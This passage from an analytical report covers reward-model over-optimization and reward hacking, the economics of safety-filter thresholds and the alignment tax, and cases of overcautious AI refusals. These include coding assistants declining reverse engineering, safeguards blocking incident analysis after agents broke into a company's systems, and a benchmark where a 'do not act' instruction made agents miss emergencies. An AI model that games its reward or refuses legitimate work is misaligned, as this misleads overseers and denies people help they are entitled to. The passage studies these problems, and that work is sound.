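Ensemble members can share one large network, or backbone, which takes much less computation than running separate models. The backbone processes the answer, and several small final layers, or heads, each turn its activations into a score. If the backbone ends in 4,096 activations, each extra head adds only about 4,096 multiplications per answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network reduced over-optimization compared with a single reward model. But the heads probably share even more errors than separate models do, because they all depend on the same activations. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adapted the inner layers, using small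 add-on matrices, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate heads.

| Method | Scoring compute | Measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of k models | k models | Yes |
| Shared backbone with k heads | Slightly more than one model | Yes, but the heads share most of their errors |
| Weight averaging | One model | No |

A developer could also spend the compute on one larger reward model. On both of Eisenstein and colleagues' tasks, a single 770-million-parameter model did better than five 220-million-parameter models together, even though the five have 1.1 billion parameters in total. A single 3-billion-parameter model roughly matched five 770-million-parameter models on summaries and did slightly worse on dialogue. Coste and colleagues point out that larger reward models need larger pretrained models, which are expensive to create. This expense matters less to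 a developer who already has a larger pretrained model.

### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty and early stopping are cruder forms of caution. They need no extra reward models, but they limit every kind of change to the policy, including changes that the reward model scores correctly. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had about the same gold score with or without the penalty.

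Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization with a single reward model and noisy labels, and the final gold score fell substantially. A weight of 0.01 was enough with either cautious rule, and the score did not fall notably.

The dialogue results from Eisenstein and colleagues show how much improvement a heavy penalty prevents. They trained policies with different penalty weights and scored them with the larger reward model. Higher scores are better, and the ensembles average their members' rewards.

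| Penalty weight | One 220-million model | Five 220-million models | One 3-billion model | Five 3-billion models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | not given | not given | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.300 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

At a weight of 0.3, the policy can hardly change, so a better reward model makes almost no difference. At the best weight for each, the scores range from 1.43 to 2.65. The ensembles did best with at most about half the penalty that single models needed, so the two kinds of caution partly replace each other. But the best weights in the table are probably too low, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and an independent language model judge showed more over-optimization than the larger reward model did.

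How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it fitted the results closely. A developer who stops at a quarter of the divergence that the data supports gets about half of the available improvement. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 allows about 12% more improvement if the developer relaxes the KL limit to match.

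Developers can also label answers from the changed policy and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data covers such answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset, which keeps a policy close to its starting model, can increase reward hacking when the policy is later trained on fresh answers.

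### Whether larger reward models need less caution

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so policies trained against them could move further and improve more before quality fell. Eisenstein and colleagues' results agree. For a single reward model on dialogue, the best penalty weight fell from 0.1 at 220 million parameters to 0.05 at 770 million and 0.025 at 3 billion. Using the smallest model's penalty with the largest model would lower the score from 2.32 to 1.59.

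Enlarging the reward model does not eliminate over-optimization. Coste and colleagues still gained from cautious scoring when the reward model was about as large as the policy. Enlarging the policy does not eliminate the problem either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter policy still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence from earlier studies. Larger models over-optimized less in one study of direct alignment, but more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards in another study.

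The newest evidence on reward-model size comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories, trained policies on the verdicts, and used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to rate the policies' stories. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Size helped less consistently when judges reasoned first.

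The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict, as measured on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak rating when it trained on a verdict-only judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training. With the verdict-only judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the lower peaks. The gold judge is also a model, and its judgments may be wrong.

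Coste and colleagues had noticed something similar in a small experiment, in which the reward model with the worst loss on ordinary pairs was the one that did not lead to over-optimization. If accuracy is such a poor guide, a developer who upgrades to a larger or more accurate reward model can't safely relax the penalty for that reason alone. To find out how much caution the new model needs, the developer has to train policies at several penalty weights and judge them by some other measure, which takes more compute.

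## Whether developers have reason to pay

Developers usually decide for themselves how much to spend on hardening. But when a filter misses a harmful request, other people suffer most of the damage, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on it. Developers may still have enough reason to pay, because filters have become cheap and a public failure can be very expensive. They also compete with companies whose filters are weaker or absent.

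### Private and social thresholds

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and answering costs p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which means p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In an invented example, a false block costs the developer \$0.10 in lost goodwill, and a missed harm costs it \$10,000 in legal fees and bad publicity. The developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If the average missed harm costs society \$10 million, the best threshold for society is about 1 in 100 million. That average could be realistic even if nearly all missed harmful requests caused no damage, as long as one in a thousand caused \$10 billion of damage.

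A request with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being harmful falls between the two thresholds. Answering it costs the developer one cent on average, which is less than the ten cents it costs to block it, so the developer answers, at an average cost to society of \$10.

The same gap affects spending on better classifiers. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Raising recall by five percentage points stops another 500 harmful requests a month. Stopping them is worth \$5 million to the developer and \$5 billion to society, so a developer that counts only its own losses would reject an improvement costing \$20 million a month.

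The gap is probably smaller for reward models. If a reward model overrates bad answers, the developer gets a worse product, and customers may notice. The exception is a flaw that customers like, such as flattery.

False blocks can also cost society more than they cost the developer. If a filter stops a hospital's security team from analyzing an attack, the developer may lose only ten cents of goodwill while the hospital loses \$1,000. If a missed harm still costs \$10 million, the best threshold for such requests is about 1 in 10,000. A developer that blocks at 1 in 100,000 is too strict with them, even though it is too lenient with most other requests.

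### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the alignment tax, or safety tax. It includes lost performance, extra computing and slower development. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax, for example by coordinating so that rivals pay it too, and reducing it through better technique. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara point out that nobody would have a reason to deploy the unsafe version if the tax were zero.

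For some filters, the tax is now close to zero. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, flag about 0.05% of traffic and add about 1% to computing costs. On the invented service, that would mean about 500,000 false blocks a month, costing \$50,000 at ten cents each, plus \$100,000 in extra computing if an answer costs one cent to produce. With 95% recall, the filter would stop 9,500 harmful requests a month, so it would pay for itself if each of those requests would otherwise have cost the developer more than about \$16, even if the developer ignored the harm to society.

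*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise predicts that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods in general when they are simple to implement and do little damage to a model's abilities. But the tax does not fall automatically as models grow. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often chat models refused culturally sensitive questions than benign ones. The average gap was 11.5 percentage points, and among 17 models it had no clear relationship with size. In two model families, the gap grew with each stage of training. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size, but the result suggests that developers have to work to lower the tax.

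A low average also understates the losses from specialists, the customers who matter most to this argument. Suppose a security consultant pays \$2,400 a year, and one false block in 100 drives such a customer away. Each false block then costs the developer an average of \$24 in lost revenue instead of ten cents, and its best threshold rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 400. The more easily specialists can switch to another model, the more a profit-seeking developer will loosen its filter for them.

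### Why competition could make small costs decisive

A strict company may lose honest specialists to a rival, and the attackers it blocks may go to the same rival and cause the same harm. If nine in ten blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, blocking prevents only a tenth of the damage, and the best threshold for society rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. This should matter most to a developer that cares about the harm itself, because one that cares only about blame still benefits when the attacker uses another company's model.

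*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the race to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, companies undervalue waiting because they fear coming second, so they minimize the alignment tax. The paper cites laboratories that closed their safety teams as evidence. A company can lose the race through a month's delay but probably not through a 1% rise in computing costs, so the argument applies better to pauses and long tests than to an inexpensive filter.

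### The reverse-engineering dispute

In autumn 2026, false alarms gave some customers a reason to switch. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to use AI coding assistants for reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program or device apart to learn how it works. People used it to remove tracking from their televisions or revive devices that the manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, reported that Claude Code then began refusing to decompile software, or turn a finished program back into readable code. Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, received warnings or lost their accounts.

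One of them was a security researcher known as log4j, who had been examining a Samsung television. OpenAI closed the account on October 23 for "cyber abuse" without naming a specific activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), and log4j lost about \$500. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, then wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that Codex did not prohibit reverse engineering. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologized, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

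Koebler interpreted the restrictions as large companies protecting other large companies from their customers. In OpenAI's case, the apology and Gogineni's statement make an ordinary false positive more likely, since attackers also decompile software to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Tom's Hardware found no official statement and suggested that Anthropic might fear lawsuits from software makers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* found no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking had triggered the restrictions.

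At least one professional began moving his work to other models. Matt Brown, a consultant at the security firm Brown Fine Security, told reporters that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in those models and in his own hardware. He used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had switched for a more urgent reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, it tried to use Claude models to help analyze the attack. According to 新智元, the safeguards misclassified the attack logs as an attack and blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, using it to decode the attackers' hidden code and reconstruct about 17,000 of their actions. This also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company,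 so Hugging Face might have preferred a local model even without the refusals.

These cases show that false positives can drive away valuable customers, but not how many leave. CafeF notes that OpenAI has published no figures on similar bans, and none of the reports on the dispute gives a count of canceled subscriptions. Angry posts are a poor measure of cancellations, because customers may complain but keep paying, or leave without posting anything.

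Developers of open-weight models meet some of this demand without deciding where to set a threshold. They can train a model to refuse, but they cannot make people who download it run a separate classifier, and users can often remove the refusals with further training. They also don't have to verify security professionals or handle appeals. But running a large model at home takes expensive hardware and some skill, so most television owners will probably stay with the commercial services. Specialists are the most able to leave, and they include capable attackers.

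### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed a much more expensive commitment, which was to pause development if the company's models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. It argues that if careful companies stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

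The change supports the view that competition can lead a developer to abandon a promise to accept the alignment tax. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it also led many outsiders to expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Yet Anthropic did not weaken its filters at the same time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company kept all its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and it could adopt them at similar cost. The company has also continued to pay for hardening. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a January 2027 target. The system was meant to match or exceed everything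 that participants in the company's bounty programs could find. Anthropic judged its own success, but it did not need such a system to keep selling its models.

Until November 30, this pattern fit a simple explanation, in which a developer keeps safeguards that cost a few percent and abandons promises that might make it lose the race. On that date, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic was willing to accept a large cost, though it had said nine months earlier that it would no longer bind itself to do so.

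*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have decided that a serious failure would cost more than a delay, but a single day's share price has too many possible causes to confirm this. The pause leaves existing products on sale, so it costs less than halting all business would. Still, the pause is hard to reconcile with the claim that, under competition, even small costs determine what developers do.

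### Liability, regulation and reputation

Courts, regulators and customers can make a developer pay for more of the damage. If they raised its average loss per missed harm from \$10,000 to \$1 million, its best blocking threshold in the invented example would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Self-interest would then be enough reason for the developer to block more, even if it became no more public-spirited.

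The penalty for a bypass does not always match the damage it does. The export controls on Fable 5, for example, followed one that Anthropic considered minor. A developer that expects such a reaction has reason to block requests even when answering them would do little harm.

Several laws and codes require some kind of robustness:

| Law or code | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resist inputs designed to cause mistakes, and declare accuracy in the instructions for use (once these duties apply) |
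| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Carry out adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Use safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks |

The EU code is voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. California lets a company decide how strict its safeguards should be. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than \$1 billion in damage, but the maximum fine is \$1 million per violation. The fine alone therefore does little to close the gap between private and social costs. Lawsuits could close more of it, but a victim may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened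 without a chatbot's answer.

None of these rules sets a maximum false-positive rate. The accuracy duty for high-risk systems may cover both kinds of error, but it applies to uses such as screening job applicants, not to ordinary chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring online platforms to report the possible error rate of automated content moderation, but it does not limit that rate.

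Regulation therefore gives developers more reason to avoid missing harm but almost no more reason to avoid false blocks. A developer can satisfy a regulator by improving its classifier or by lowering its threshold, and lowering the threshold is quicker. Pressure against false blocks comes mainly from customers and bad publicity, as when OpenAI restored the researcher's account. That pressure works best for people who have an audience. CafeF describes unverified claims by other banned users, one of whom said that OpenAI had rejected an appeal by form letter in under an hour.

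### When refusing does the damage

Ten cents is a reasonable guess for the cost of blocking a homework question, but it is too low for blocking a call for help. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested AI agents with simulated tools for sending public alerts, dispatching emergency crews and looking up citizens' records. The test mixed real emergency messages with attacks meant to suppress the response to a genuine emergency or cause an unjustified action.

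The researchers scored each agent by

average harm = average of (C_missed × emergency missed + C_wrong × wrong action taken)

where each bracketed event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. They call a missed emergency a false negative. In the terms of a safety filter it is a false positive, because the agent has refused a legitimate request.

The experiment compared three settings. The first had no added defense. In the second, the cautious setting, the agent received the instruction "when in doubt, do not act; escalate". The third used a gate that searched outside text for signs of manipulation and sent an important action to a person only if it found such signs. The gate also told the agent to ignore commands in the outside text.

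| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Emergencies missed | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No defense | 2.7% | 37.5% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cautious | 1.8% | 65.0% | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gate | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No defense | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cautious | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gate | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
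| GPT-5 | No defense | 0.0% | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Cautious | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 | Gate | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.60 |

Caution did the most harm with all three models. At most 3.7% of attacks succeeded without it, so it could prevent very few, and it made the agents miss many more emergencies. Yusuf and colleagues prove that, in general, extra caution increases total harm whenever the newly missed emergencies do more harm than the prevented attacks would have done.

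Judging by the percentages, the 100% figures come from only nine emergencies for Sonnet and eight for GPT-5. The researchers also counted passing an emergency to a person as a failure unless they had decided that this was an adequate response, and operators in a real control room might be more lenient. The attacks came from public collections and were mostly easy to resist. With a skilled attacker, there would be more harm for caution to prevent, but the gate would probably miss more attacks. The one attack that got past the gate contained none of the phrases the gate searched for.

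The agents' mistakes depended heavily on wording. Haiku missed 18% of emergencies described in call transcripts and 83% of those described in terse disaster messages. Microsoft's content filter, which screened GPT-5's inputs, also blocked some reports of real emergencies before the model could read them. Under the threshold rule, if ignoring an emergency is as bad as obeying an attacker, the agent should refuse only when an attack is more likely than not. A company that uses one threshold for both emergency dispatch and casual chat will set it badly wrong for at least one of them.

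### How common harmful requests are

Even a developer that knew both costs would need to know how many requests are harmful. The blank image that made models refuse more harmless prompts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also stopped some harmful answers. That extra caution is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least k times as bad as a false refusal, where

k = (1 − π) / π × (added refusals of harmless prompts) / (harmful answers prevented)

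Both changes are in percentage points, and π is the share of requests that are harmful. The researchers measured the second fraction and left π for the companies that run the models to supply. The last two columns use specific values of π.

| Model | Added refusals of harmless prompts | Harmful answers prevented | k if 8% of requests are harmful | k if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
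| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 points | 18 points | 33 | 283,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 points | 6 points | 44 | 383,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 points | 5 points | 78 | 680,000 |

In the invented example, a missed harm is 100,000 times as bad for the developer as a false block, and 100 million times as bad for society. The extra refusals are worthwhile for both if 8% of requests are harmful, but only for society if 1 in 100,000 is. The image hardly affected neutral prompts on most models, so the relevant share is the share of dangerous-sounding requests that are really harmful, which is probably between these two figures.

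The benefits in the table are uncertain, since each percentage point represents one prompt out of 100, and the reduction for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. Other models refused more harmless prompts with little or no benefit. With the image, the open model Qwen3-VL 8B refused 29 percentage points more of the harmless prompts, but it had little room to improve because it answered only 2% of the harmful ones without an image. For Pixtral 12B, also an open model, the image raised the share of harmful answers from 48% to 81%.

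Refusal rates on some models changed with the color or size of an image that contained no information. It seems unlikely that any developer chose these effects by weighing the tradeoffs. The threshold rule describes what a developer should do with good estimates, but some of the caution in current models is an accident of training.

Good estimates of how common harmful requests are would take a lot of work. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, people would have to label a million random requests to find about ten harmful ones, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. A developer can avoid most of this work by labeling only the requests that a lenient classifier flags, but the estimate leaves out every harmful request that the classifier misses.
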